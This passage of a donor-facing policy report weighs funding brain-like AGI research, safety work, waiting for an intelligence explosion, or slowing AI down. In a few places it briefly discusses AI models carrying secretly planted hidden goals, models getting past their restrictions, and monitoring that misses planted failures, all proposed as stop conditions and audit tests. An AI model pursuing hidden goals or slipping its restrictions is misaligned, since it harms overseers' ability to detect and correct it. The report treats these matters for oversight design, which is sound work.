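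Events since February have weakened McCaleb's first reason. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes an independent test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (unrelated to Astera). The test puts an AI into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it must work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems fail in new situations, though the test does not show that Astra can learn from few examples or keep learning for months.

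Investors have also begun to fund alternatives. A company founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun raised $1 billion in its first round, according to QOSHE. Laffaz's *Unconventional AI secures $475 million seed funding at $4.5 billion valuation* reports on a two-month-old company that designs brain-inspired computers. George responds that start-ups must always prepare for the next demonstration and funding round, which distracts them from basic problems. This argument is stronger for Tsao's experiments, which may produce nothing to sell for many years, than for the AGI laboratory.

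By the share method, Astera's $1 billion would bring AGI about half a day sooner at 2026 spending levels. Viewed as a bet on a neglected path, the money would need only a 1 in 730 chance of bringing AGI a year sooner to give the same expected speedup. But it is spread over ten years, so if AGI arrives in five, about half of it will be spent too late to affect the date.

### Whether a brain-like AGI would be easier to understand

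McCaleb's second reason matters more to a donor worried about risk. He told Forbes that people would have a better chance of understanding an AI that worked more like the brain than one that was "very alien". His complaint about current systems has support from OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who describes AI as "grown, more than designed" and its results as harder to interpret (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*).

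This does not show that a brain-like system would be better. Neuroscientists cannot yet explain how the brain plans or imagines, as Astera said when it announced its neuroscience programme. People often predict each other's behaviour well by relying on shared human motives, which an AGI might not have.

One of the most detailed criticisms comes from Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera itself. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* he calls the comparison with today's models a red herring, because a brain-like AGI would raise four problems even if it were easier to understand than they are:

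- some of what it knew might be impossible to put into words, like the many habits of a charming salesperson
- its picture of the world would have millions of parts, and people might need to study each one carefully
- it would keep learning, so an explanation could soon be out of date
- a laboratory that kept pausing its AGI to examine it would fall behind a less careful rival.

The ability to keep learning is one of the main features Astera wants to build, so progress towards its technical goal would make the third problem worse.

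Byrnes is more worried about motives. He expects a brain-like AGI to learn by seeking reward, which its programmers would have to define. If they defined it badly, the AGI could be indifferent to whether people lived or died, and nobody yet knows how to define it well. He thinks today's chatbots behave reasonably well largely because they learn by imitating people, and that this good behavior would not carry over to a system that learned mainly from reward. A new design could therefore make some existing safety research useless.

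Byrnes also thinks Astera's two aims depend on different parts of the brain. The cortex does most of the learning that interests George's team, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the drives behind hunger, affection and a sense of justice. He expects research on those drives to help with safety, but thinks further work on how the cortex learns would barely help.

The questions in Astera's *Neuro-AI* are about learning, planning, reasoning and the structure of the neocortex. One is about how an agent connects a reward with the actions that earned it, but none is about what the reward should be. A donor could offer to pay for work on that question, which would add much less to capability than work on the others.

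A brain-like approach that brought AGI sooner would have to be safer by enough to make up for the lost safety work. Suppose the transition risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. If the approach brought AGI one year sooner, the world would miss the reduction from 20% to 18%, so the new AGI would have to be at least two percentage points safer than a transformer of the same ability. If it came two years sooner, it would have to be almost four points safer.

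Astera could test the claim on small systems now. One team could secretly give an unwanted goal to both a brain-like model and a transformer that performs equally well. Outside researchers would then try to find the goal in each. If they found it no faster in the brain-like model, the safety argument for the programme would be much weaker.

### Open results

Astera plans to publish its research. McCaleb writes that work across the whole field serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away". The neuroscience programme will publish only outside traditional journals, so that its results come out faster and are more useful. Astera also has a Head of Open Science, Prachee Avasthi.

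Astera's safety policy is more cautious. *AI Safety* says that Astera continually assesses potential harms and carefully evaluates the implications of releasing code or results. Astera made much the same promise in an earlier description, *AGI Program*. Neither statement names a person who can stop a release or gives an example of a result Astera would hold back.

Openness has safety benefits because it lets outside researchers find errors, study a new design before anyone builds a large version, and warn others if it is dangerous. Astera hopes that finding one approach to be much safer or riskier than another could redirect the whole field, which would be hard to do without sharing the finding.

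But if Astera found a much better learning method, the companies with the most computing power would be the first to use it at scale. Astera could not take the discovery back, and its own caution would make little difference because other people would build the AGI. They might also copy only the parts that improved performance and add them to a transformer, which would give them the new abilities without any gain in understanding.

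A donor can set different publication terms for different kinds of results. Brain recordings, safety tests and methods for examining models are usually good candidates for immediate release. A learning method that matches a leading model's performance with a tenth of the data or computing power should go to outside reviewers before publication.

### Differential technological development

Astera's best defence is that it could replace a dangerous technology with a safer one. This argument relies on differential technological development, Nick Bostrom's 2002 term for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He thought that bans would rarely stop a technology with large commercial value, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrived.

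Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom originally listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. Bostrom hoped it would help defend against dangerous nanotechnology, the same threat that had made Yudkowsky want to hurry in 2000. Nielsen, who wrote the notes while at Astera, replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, partly because worries about nanotechnology have faded and worries about AI have grown.

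Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less harmful, such as software that monitors an AI model
- defensive technologies, which protect people from it, such as tools that find and repair security flaws
- substitute technologies, which provide similar benefits with less danger.

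The value of a protective technology depends on when it arrives relative to the danger. A vaccine that arrives a year before a new virus is worth far more than one that arrives a year after. Astera's AGI would be a substitute technology only if it proved safer than transformers; otherwise, it would be another route to AGI.

Nielsen shows how difficult this kind of classification can be. A missile shield sounds defensive, but it might make a country more willing to strike first because the country would fear retaliation less. Experts also disagree about brain-computer interfaces, devices that read or alter brain activity. These might help people keep up with advanced AI, or give governments and companies a new way to control people. Astera's neuroscience programme depends on such devices, so the same doubt applies to its $600 million. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different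 backgrounds review each classification regularly, because an initial judgement may not stay true.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a narrower version in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", in which "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. He favours technologies that make defence easier than attack and don't put one authority in charge. His examples include better ventilation against airborne disease, more secure software, and systems that help the public check false claims.

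Buterin shares Goertzel's fear of concentrated power, but he would speed up defences before AGI. He would also reject some of Bostrom's 2002 recommendations, which listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin supported making people legally liable for harm caused by AI. If liability proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Such a cut would require strong central institutions, which shows that defence and decentralisation can conflict.

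### AI tools that reduce risk

Differential development can also mean choosing which uses of AI arrive first. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue that donors should speed up particular applications without waiting for the market to produce them. They describe three groups:

- tools that improve judgement, such as AI forecasters
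- tools that help people cooperate, for example by negotiating agreements or checking that each side keeps them
- tools aimed at a particular danger, such as software that automates safety research or screens orders for dangerous DNA.

A donor can often bring a useful AI tool forward without improving the underlying model. A tool for monitoring a treaty, for example, may need specialist data, a reliable way to test its answers, a secure interface and officials trained to use it. Under the share method, $10 million brings AGI forward by at most seven minutes, but the same sum might bring one such tool forward by months.

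Some projects are much more likely than others to be funded without donors. Companies already buy software that finds security flaws, so a gift there may only replace their spending, although hospitals and small charities could still need help. Few customers will pay for a tool to verify an AI treaty before anyone has signed it. Drug companies will fund AI research on diseases that are profitable to treat, while a donor could pay for data and trials on diseases that mainly affect poor countries.

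These tools can also add to capability. Data that teaches a model to forecast wars might also teach it to plan better in general, and a program that finds security flaws can help attackers. A donor can limit the first problem by keeping valuable training data out of general models, and the second by giving defenders access before anyone else.

### When safety research speeds up capability

Safety research faces the same difficulty, because companies want models that do what people ask. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better answer from each pair a model gives. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

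Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people could compare examples of an AI's behaviour to teach it goals that are easy to recognise but hard to define. The researchers, who included Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

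The method also turned out to be commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of its predecessor GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, whose success brought a lot of money into AI. A donor who had funded the early research for the sake of safety would also have helped create the product that intensified the race.

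Paul Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He wanted to start with the simplest method that might work, since researchers would need it before they could try harder ones, such as using AI to help people judge answers they could not check alone. He thought it had a limited effect on commercial progress, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that withholding it would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated what models could do and progress was more sudden once someone found out.

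His argument about imitation is fair, since companies had strong reasons to make their models helpful and would probably have found another way. But even if human feedback brought AGI forward by only three months, it had to lower the transition risk by about half a percentage point to make up for the lost time, on the same assumptions as before. Nobody has measured either effect. Donors should judge any safety grant by whether it brings the necessary safety work forward by more than it brings AGI forward.

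If a company would pay for the research because it improves a product, a donor's gift is more likely to speed up AI capabilities and less likely to be needed. Some research with commercial value may still be worth funding. For example, a tool that reveals a model's hidden goals could help customers, but most of its value might lie in preventing a catastrophe.

The answer is mixed for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has released a large open set of interpretability tools, and predicts that companies will do much more. Simplex, which Astera describes as its largest safety effort, is developing a theory of how artificial and biological networks organise information, and tools to apply it to leading AI systems. The theory could also help someone design a more capable network, so Simplex's results need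 the same review as George's.

Funding for AGI safety outside the companies has been small. Byrnes cites a rough estimate of $150 million a year worldwide, based on figures up to 2024 and including the companies' safety teams. He thinks well under 1% of it went to technical alignment research that is not about language models, which would be less than $1.5 million a year. Astera's AGI programme will average $100 million a year. A donor who believes in brain-inspired AGI could therefore increase the related safety research many times over for a small part of the programme's cost.

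### Forms of funding

The form of a gift determines how long the donor keeps any influence. An unrestricted grant gives the recipient the most freedom, which suits a small nonprofit whose judgement the donor trusts. The donor can ask questions before paying and can refuse to renew, but has little power in between. A board seat may help, as Open Philanthropy hoped it would at OpenAI, but the donor's influence shrinks as larger funders arrive.

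With a staged grant, the donor pays in parts and decides each time whether to continue. Suppose a project costs $100 million to complete, but the first $25 million shows whether it is working. If one project in ten passes that test, the average cost of trying a project is $25 million plus a tenth of the remaining $75 million, or $32.5 million. The same $100 million can then start three projects on average, which makes Legg's idea of backing several teams more affordable. The donor loses control over whether a project continues if the recipient can easily raise the next payment elsewhere, and successful recipients usually can.

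A prize pays only for a result. Astera has used one, the Hidden Science Competition, which offered cash to graduate researchers in the life sciences for useful unpublished work. The donor decides what to reward, but cannot control how people pursue it or what they do afterwards. Prizes work badly for problems whose solutions are hard to judge, because competitors will satisfy the rules in the easiest way. Prizes also exclude teams that cannot afford to work without upfront funding. A prize for finding goals hidden in a model would suit safety research better than a prize for general intelligence.

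Equity gives an investor votes and perhaps a profit to spend on safety. The votes give little influence over a large company, since $1 billion would have bought about 0.1% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation. Later funding rounds shrink an early investor's share, and a sale of the company can end the investor's influence. The investor also becomes richer if the company moves quickly, which may make it harder for them to ask for a delay.

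A donor can give computing time instead of money, limit it to agreed projects and cut it off if the recipient breaks the rules. The donor loses that control when the recipient finds other chips or copies the finished model to chips the donor doesn't control. The restriction can also fail even if the recipient follows the rules. If a company planned to spend $10 million on computing for safety research and a donor supplies that computing free, the company can spend the $10 million on making its models more capable.

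Donors have the most control when they set up their own laboratory. They can choose the staff, the research, the pace and what to publish, without having to please investors. McCaleb and Chou (2026), in *Sharpening Astera's focus*, write that each of Astera's divisions has a leader with "CEO-like authority" and long-term funding. Astera also uses grants, contracts, competitions and investments. But the donor may be the person who most needs oversight. The donor's control is also limited, because researchers can leave and take their knowledge with them, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI, and no one can control ideas once they are published.

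### Who can stop the work

A stop condition is an agreed result that requires a laboratory to pause. Pachocki describes one for OpenAI in an article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. He says the company would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor alignment "beyond a certain level". This is the right kind of condition, but nobody outside OpenAI can enforce it without knowing the level, who measures it, and how long a pause would last.

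A small laboratory needs conditions suited to its own work. It might have to pause if a model matched leading systems using a tenth of their training data, if a model got past its restrictions, or if monitoring missed more than an agreed share of planted failures. Staff should keep their salaries during a pause, because people who would otherwise lose their jobs have a strong reason to interpret a result favourably.

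Outside evaluators should do the measuring. They need access to unreleased models and training records, freedom to report bad news, and a fee that does not depend on what they find. If the laboratory alone can choose and dismiss them, they will find it hard to be strict. A donor could pay for evaluations through an outside fund, so that the evaluators would not depend directly on the laboratory. OpenAI has supported research in a similar way. Its *Advancing independent research AI alignment* describes a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, with another organisation helping to administer the grant.

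Conflicts of interest can be harder to avoid at a donor's own laboratory. At Astera, McCaleb provides the money and is chief executive of the neuroscience and AGI divisions, while Chou, his spouse, is president of the foundation that supports both divisions. They know the technical work well and have more of their own money at stake than any outside adviser, but neither is independent of the other. Astera employs Byrnes, who publicly disputes a central part of its safety case. This is a good sign, though a research fellow can criticise a decision without being able to stop it.

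A company can give trustees who do not profit from speed some control over who runs it. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 for this purpose. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and a special class of shares lets them elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority.

Trustees have limited power under this arrangement. When Anthropic first described its trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Trustees also depend on the company for much of their information, and they choose directors but don't manage the work themselves. Staff and investors can defy those directors, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Trustees are in a stronger position if they also hold something the laboratory still needs, such as the unpaid part of a grant.

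### Terms a donor could use

A donor and a laboratory could agree on terms like these before the donor gives any money. A lawyer would have to adapt them to the country and the form of the gift.

1. The grant pays only for a listed set of projects. The laboratory reports what it already spends on similar work and does not reduce that amount.
2. The donor pays no more than a quarter at the start and puts the rest in a separate account under independent trustees.
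3. The trustees release each later payment only after an outside evaluator has reported on technical progress and safety. The donor and the laboratory choose the evaluator together, and neither can dismiss the evaluator alone.
4. The laboratory pauses the relevant work if it reaches a written stop condition, and the trustees decide when it may resume. The grant covers salaries for six months of any pause.
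5. The laboratory publishes safety findings promptly. Outside reviewers have 60 days to examine any result that could greatly increase capability, and the trustees can delay its release.
6. Everyone who makes decisions about the grant discloses family ties, investments and job offers connected with the laboratory. Nobody with such an interest can be a trustee or an evaluator.
7. The laboratory gives 90 days' notice before it changes its legal form, sells a controlling share or grants an exclusive licence. The donor can then recover unspent money, and the contract states who can enforce the original purpose and by what date.
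8. If the project ends early, the remaining money goes to safety research at another organisation.

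## Comparing the gift with waiting, safety work and slowing down

Suppose a donor could spend $1 billion on speeding up AGI. By the share method, the money would bring AGI forward by about half a day at 2026 spending levels. The donor could instead save the money for later, fund safety work, or help slow AI down. The calculations that follow are illustrative and original to this report, and donors should replace the assumptions with their own.

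### What half a day is worth

About 170,000 people die each day, out of roughly 8.2 billion. If AGI ended all deaths on arrival, getting it a day sooner would save 0.002% of the people now alive. That would justify adding at most 0.002 percentage points of extinction risk. Getting it half a day sooner would save 85,000 people and justify adding at most about 0.001 points, or one chance in 96,000.

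The limit doesn't rise if AGI gives people much longer lives. Each person it saved might gain 1,400 years, but that is also how much each person killed in a catastrophe would lose. If AGI also doubled the quality of life, the limit would rise by only about 5%, because everyone would enjoy the improvement just half a day sooner. The limit would fall if AGI prevented only half of all deaths.

The limit is far stricter for a donor who accepts the argument in "Astronomical Waste" that a very long future loses almost nothing by starting a little later. If that future lasts more than a billion years, starting it a year sooner is worth less than removing a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it.

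| How much sooner AGI arrives | People saved | Highest acceptable added risk, counting people now alive | Highest acceptable added risk, counting a billion-year future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours, if returns to spending diminish steeply | 17,000 | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 3.7 trillion |
| Half a day, the starting estimate | 85,000 | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 730 billion |
| 3 days, on the narrowest measure of AI spending | 510,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 120 billion |
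| 12 days, on an optimistic view of a neglected approach | 2 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 30 billion |
| 1 year, for comparison | 62 million | 1 in 130 | 1 in 1 billion |

If the gift only replaces money that investors would have supplied, it gains no time and no added risk is worth accepting.

### Whether the gift raises or lowers the risk

The next table shows the effect of bringing AGI forward by half a day under four assumptions about transition risk. In every row, safety work removes 10% of that risk each year, and humanity faces a background risk of 0.1% a year until AGI arrives. In the last row, the gift also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a laboratory five percentage points safer than its rivals reaches AGI first.

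| Effect of the gift | Expected lives, counting people now alive | Humanity's chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|
| Costs half a day of safety work, risk starts at 20% | 169,000 lost | Falls by 1 in 36,000 |
| Costs half a day of safety work, risk starts at 5% | 22,000 saved | Falls by 1 in 170,000 |
| Costs no safety work, risk starts at 20% | 68,000 saved | Rises by 1 in 910,000 |
| Costs half a day of safety work but helps a safer laboratory, risk starts at 20% | 241,000 saved | Rises by 1 in 45,000 |

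The third row shows 68,000 lives instead of 85,000 because it includes a 20% chance that AGI kills the people it would otherwise save.

The two moral views disagree only in the second row, where the risk starts at 5%. In that case, an earlier AGI helps people now alive but slightly reduces humanity's chance of a good future. For a donor who cares only about people now alive, the loss if the risk is 20% is about eight times the gain if it is 5%. If they think the risk is one of those two figures, they should make the gift only if they are at least 89% sure it is 5%.

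In the first three rows, a better estimate of the speedup would change the size of each effect but not whether it is a gain or a loss. If the gift brought AGI forward by 12 days, for example, those numbers would be about 24 times larger. In the last row, a larger speedup can turn the gain into a loss. Helping the safer laboratory saves about 410,000 expected lives however large the speedup is, but the harm from the lost safety work grows with every day gained. That harm outweighs the benefit once the speedup exceeds about 1.2 days, counting people now alive, or about 0.9 days, counting humanity's chance of a good future.

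The size of the speedup also matters when the gift adds a fixed amount of risk. Suppose safety work keeps pace, but news of the gift leads rivals to cut their testing, which adds a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe. The expected loss would be 164,000 lives, more than a half-day speedup would save but fewer than a three-day speedup would.

In the last row, more than 70% of the benefit comes from the lower risk. A donor who relies on that case is mainly buying safety, and should ask whether $1 billion would buy more safety elsewhere.

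### The same money spent on saving lives now

Even a harmless speedup has to do more good than other uses of the money. Suppose a malaria charity saves a life for $5,000, which is within the range charity evaluators give for the best programmes. With $1 billion, it would save 200,000 people, if it could spend that much at the same price. These people would benefit from AGI as much as the 85,000 whom an earlier AGI would save, as long as it arrived within their lifetimes.

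The charity therefore does more good even on the assumptions that most favour acceleration. To match it, the gift would have to bring AGI forward by about 1.2 days without adding any risk. The charity would probably run out of its cheapest opportunities before it had spent $1 billion, but it would still do more good than half a day of acceleration as long as saving a life cost less than about $11,800 on average.

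Donors who worry about AI can still fund this option. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave away more than $600 million in their 2025 fiscal year. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health, including work on malaria, vitamin A deficiency and clean water.

### Keeping the money for an intelligence explosion

The donor could also invest the $1 billion and give it away later. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks large donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI does research so quickly that technology advances far faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

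MacAskill discussed the idea with his colleague Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about early-stage research. They think a donor who expects transformative AI should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because markets do not seem to have priced in such AI.

Some investors already hope for growth on that scale. A commenter in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* thought 50% to 100% a year was a reasonable return to expect from hedge funds that bet on AI, based on their past performance. At those rates, money would grow tenfold in about three to six years and a hundredfold in about seven to eleven. But a few good years at some funds are weak evidence about the next ten years, and most people can't invest in such funds unless they are very rich.

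The other main reason to wait is that AI would let a donor buy much more work. Charities grow slowly today because they struggle to hire good people. If AI could fully replace human workers, a donor could direct large numbers of automated researchers to neglected problems, such as defending against biological weapons, securing computer systems and understanding what happens inside AI models. MacAskill and Davidson also expect prices to change so quickly that donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

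They see several weaknesses in their own case for waiting. New donors might already be paying for the best projects, and too much money could attract fraudsters or distort a field. A richer world might also have fewer problems that charity can solve. MacAskill worries most that learning to give well might take years of real-world trial and error, which AI labour could not shorten. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

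A donor who waits may also stop caring about the original goal, a problem known as value drift. One remedy is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution limits its spending. This would protect the money from the donor's change of heart, but it would also stop the donor from correcting a mistake in the constitution.

### The reply to MacAskill

In a draft that Forethought shared with several people, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply published by the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) put the figure at 30% to 50%. A donor with a $1 billion budget would give away $50 million by MacAskill's estimate and $300 million to $500 million by Carol N's. If the rest grew tenfold, the donor would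 later have $9.5 billion under MacAskill's estimate and $5 billion to $7 billion under Carol N's.

Her main argument is that other donors' money will grow too. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies but cannot yet sell them. In her example, a donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waited until that money had grown to $10 billion, other donors' planned giving would have grown from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the donor would supply about 1% of the total.

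Her example may exaggerate how much other donors will give. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes a projection that wealth from leading American AI companies will add at least $37 billion a year to charitable giving. If that also grew tenfold, the donor's $10 billion would be 2.6% of the total, about one-nineteenth of a half share.

Waiting would then be better only if each 1% of philanthropic spending did at least 19 times as much good as it does now. That is conceivable, because 1% would be about $3.8 billion instead of $20 million. Whether waiting is better depends on how quickly returns diminish as total giving grows. MacAskill's argument is strongest if AI creates many new things worth buying, and Carol N's is strongest if the best opportunities are few and other donors will fund them.

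She also thinks giving now would create better opportunities later. New organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and donors need practice at judging grants. MacAskill partly agrees, since he thinks the best use of money will often be to spend it now on making later giving faster and more effective. Carol N thinks most ordinary grants already have this effect.

Her remaining objection is that MacAskill's plan assumes a world in which people have already lost much of their influence. He suggests that donors could have an aligned AI run a foundation. She would rather spend the money while people still have some control, and notes that AI can already do many useful tasks. Chen and colleagues' tests of agents suggest that donors can already buy some of the labour MacAskill wants to wait for, at least for problems that are easy to measure.

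A commenter on the online copy of Carol N's reply quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who completely rejected the idea of waiting. He thinks that by the time of an intelligence explosion, people will either have lost control already or be doing so well that money is plentiful. He also objects that investing in AI speeds up the problem the donor wants to solve. Whether it does depends on how the donor invests. Buying existing shares mostly changes who owns them, while buying new ones gives the company money to spend.

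Replying to the commenter, Carol N suggested that MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree about what is at stake. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them may matter more than preventing extinction. The donor may see how to do that only once the explosion has begun. Mowshowitz is more worried that humanity will not survive, and money given after a catastrophe would come too late to help.

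The donor can keep some money for later and still pay now for work that cannot be rushed. The same commenter mentioned growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building trial factories. Crops would still take a season to grow, even with many AI researchers studying them. The commenter thought this work should be done well before AGI because they expected the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher by then.

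A donor who waits should also consider when the investments might lose value. If governments ordered a long pause in AI development, AI shares would probably fall just as inspectors and safety researchers needed more money. A donor who hopes for such a pause should not keep the whole $1 billion in AI shares.

### How much safety work receives

If the transition risk starts at 20%, about three and a half extra hours of safety progress would save as many expected lives as bringing AGI forward by half a day at no added risk. If it starts at 5%, it would take about 16 extra hours. A gift that sped up safety work by 1% for one year would add more than three and a half days of progress, which is more than enough in either case.

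Such a speedup is plausible because $1 billion is more than six times Byrnes's estimate of a year's worldwide spending on AGI safety, although the field has grown since the 2024 figures behind that estimate. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The donor could pay for 27 grants of that size, which is probably more than the number of organisations able to do similar work.

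The OpenAI Foundation, the largest new funder, spreads its money widely. One of its three initial priority programmes is AI resilience, which supports technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience but gave no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The $1 billion it promised for 2026 also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes.

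AI resilience is a broad category that includes safer models, protection for young users, and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 the OpenAI Foundation gave away only $7.6 million. About $2 million of that went to a safety fund that has since closed and to alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

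Other rich donors mostly pay for uses of AI, though Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as funders of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan are paying for AI-powered research on disease, and Jensen and Lori Huang are giving computing capacity to scientists and universities. The Gates Foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million to programmes that use Anthropic's models for vaccine research, health work and farming.

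### How much more safety work could use

According to Carol N, MacAskill thinks the good opportunities available now amount to perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If he is right, the field could not spend $1 billion well in one year, but it might over four, at $250 million a year. Carol N thinks donors could find far more to fund. She suggests giving $100 million to people who would each choose their own grants, and points to the $20 billion she expected American campaigns to spend on the 2026 election.

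Electing wise leaders, as in her example, would be valuable during an intelligence explosion, but charities in the United States are not allowed to support or oppose candidates, so the donor would have to use personal money. The donor would also compete with many other people for the same voters' attention, a problem that neglected safety research does not have.

Safety researchers may be harder to find than money, so part of a sudden $1 billion could go to higher pay for existing ones. The donor could reduce this problem by paying for training and computing time, and by funding research that other donors neglect, such as technical alignment work that isn't about language models. On Byrnes's estimate, $20 million would be more than 13 times what that work receives in a year.

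Preparedness covers more than technical research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on institutions to govern new areas, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space. It also recommends helping more people understand the problems in advance, so that they lose less time when decisions become urgent. Much of this work is cheap, and some could wait until AI can help, but legislatures would still need time to pass laws that an AI had drafted.

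The donor's timing matters more than usual because large new donations may be coming. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, then worth $112 billion, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The fund's shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price.

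Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A donor with cash today can therefore pay for work that would otherwise go unfunded for several months. If the donor waits, newly rich employees may pay for it first. But their money could also arrive late or never. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

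Share prices could fall too. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A donor whose fortune comes from another industry could help by promising evaluators several years of funding that doesn't depend on AI shares.

### What a donor can pay for to slow AI down

Slowing AI down reverses the donor's original trade-off, since more people die waiting for AI but the transition may become safer. Suppose the transition risk is 20% and safety work during a one-year pause would cut it to 18%. About 62 million people would die during the pause, but even after subtracting those deaths, the lower risk would leave roughly 113 million more people alive on average. A campaign with a 1 in 1,700 chance of winning such a pause would therefore save about as many lives on average as bringing AI forward by half a day without adding risk.

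If the risk starts at only 5%, the same pause would leave about 18 million fewer people alive. Even if it starts at 20%, the pause would help people now alive only if safety work removed at least about 3% of that risk during the year. A pause that also stopped safety researchers from studying advanced models might not reduce the risk that much.

The donor can pay verification researchers to develop ways for countries or companies to prove that they are keeping an agreement. These researchers might test whether inspectors can tell, without learning the owner's secrets, that a data centre is idle or running ordinary services instead of training a new model. The donor can also fund outside evaluators, who can tell governments when a system is too dangerous to develop further, and advocates, who try to persuade the public and lawmakers to act on what the evaluators find.

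Verification and evaluation would be useful even if nobody agreed to a pause, because safety rules also depend on them. Advocacy could have a much larger effect but is harder to control. Tuna and Moskovitz already pay for research, policy advocacy and some lobbying to influence AI companies. Tuna compares AI to nuclear power, which she says American regulators "essentially regulated out of existence" after early accidents. She thinks sensible rules could have prevented the accidents and left the industry more room to grow.

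### How a pause can backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A campaign alone could cause some of these harms. If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, they may stop listening to anyone who warns about AI. The campaign could lead to rules that add paperwork without improving safety. It could also convince governments that AI is a strategic prize and so intensify the race, turn some supporters violent, or unite AI companies against safety researchers.

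Bostrom accepts that a failed campaign could also do good, for example by making funding for safety work look like a moderate alternative. A donor can reduce the danger by paying for advocates who make specific claims, admit uncertainty and reject violence. Advocates who predict disaster by a particular date will damage their cause if the date passes without one.

Other failures come from gaps in the pause. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret. If the rules exempted national security, research could shift to the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. Countries might cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict after accusing each other of cheating. Chips and methods could also keep improving during the pause, until AI capabilities jumped suddenly when it ended or people could run dangerous models on ordinary computers.

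Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global halt that would address several of these problems. As Bostrom describes it, their ban would cover advanced AI systems, the computing infrastructure for them, and research into better algorithms. That would leave much less room for an overhang. But governments would have to watch researchers as well as data centres, and a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

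A pause could also succeed and still do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. It would leave the world exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI and to other risks that better AI might reduce. It could also cause a recession, which might lead people to see the world as a fight over limited resources.

Supporters of a pause can answer that 2026 is no longer too early. Amodei, who wants a slower pace instead of a halt, thinks today's models give safety researchers plenty to study. Supporters also expect a recession to do little damage compared with a catastrophe. That is a good answer if the risk of catastrophe is near 20%, but much weaker if it is below 1%.

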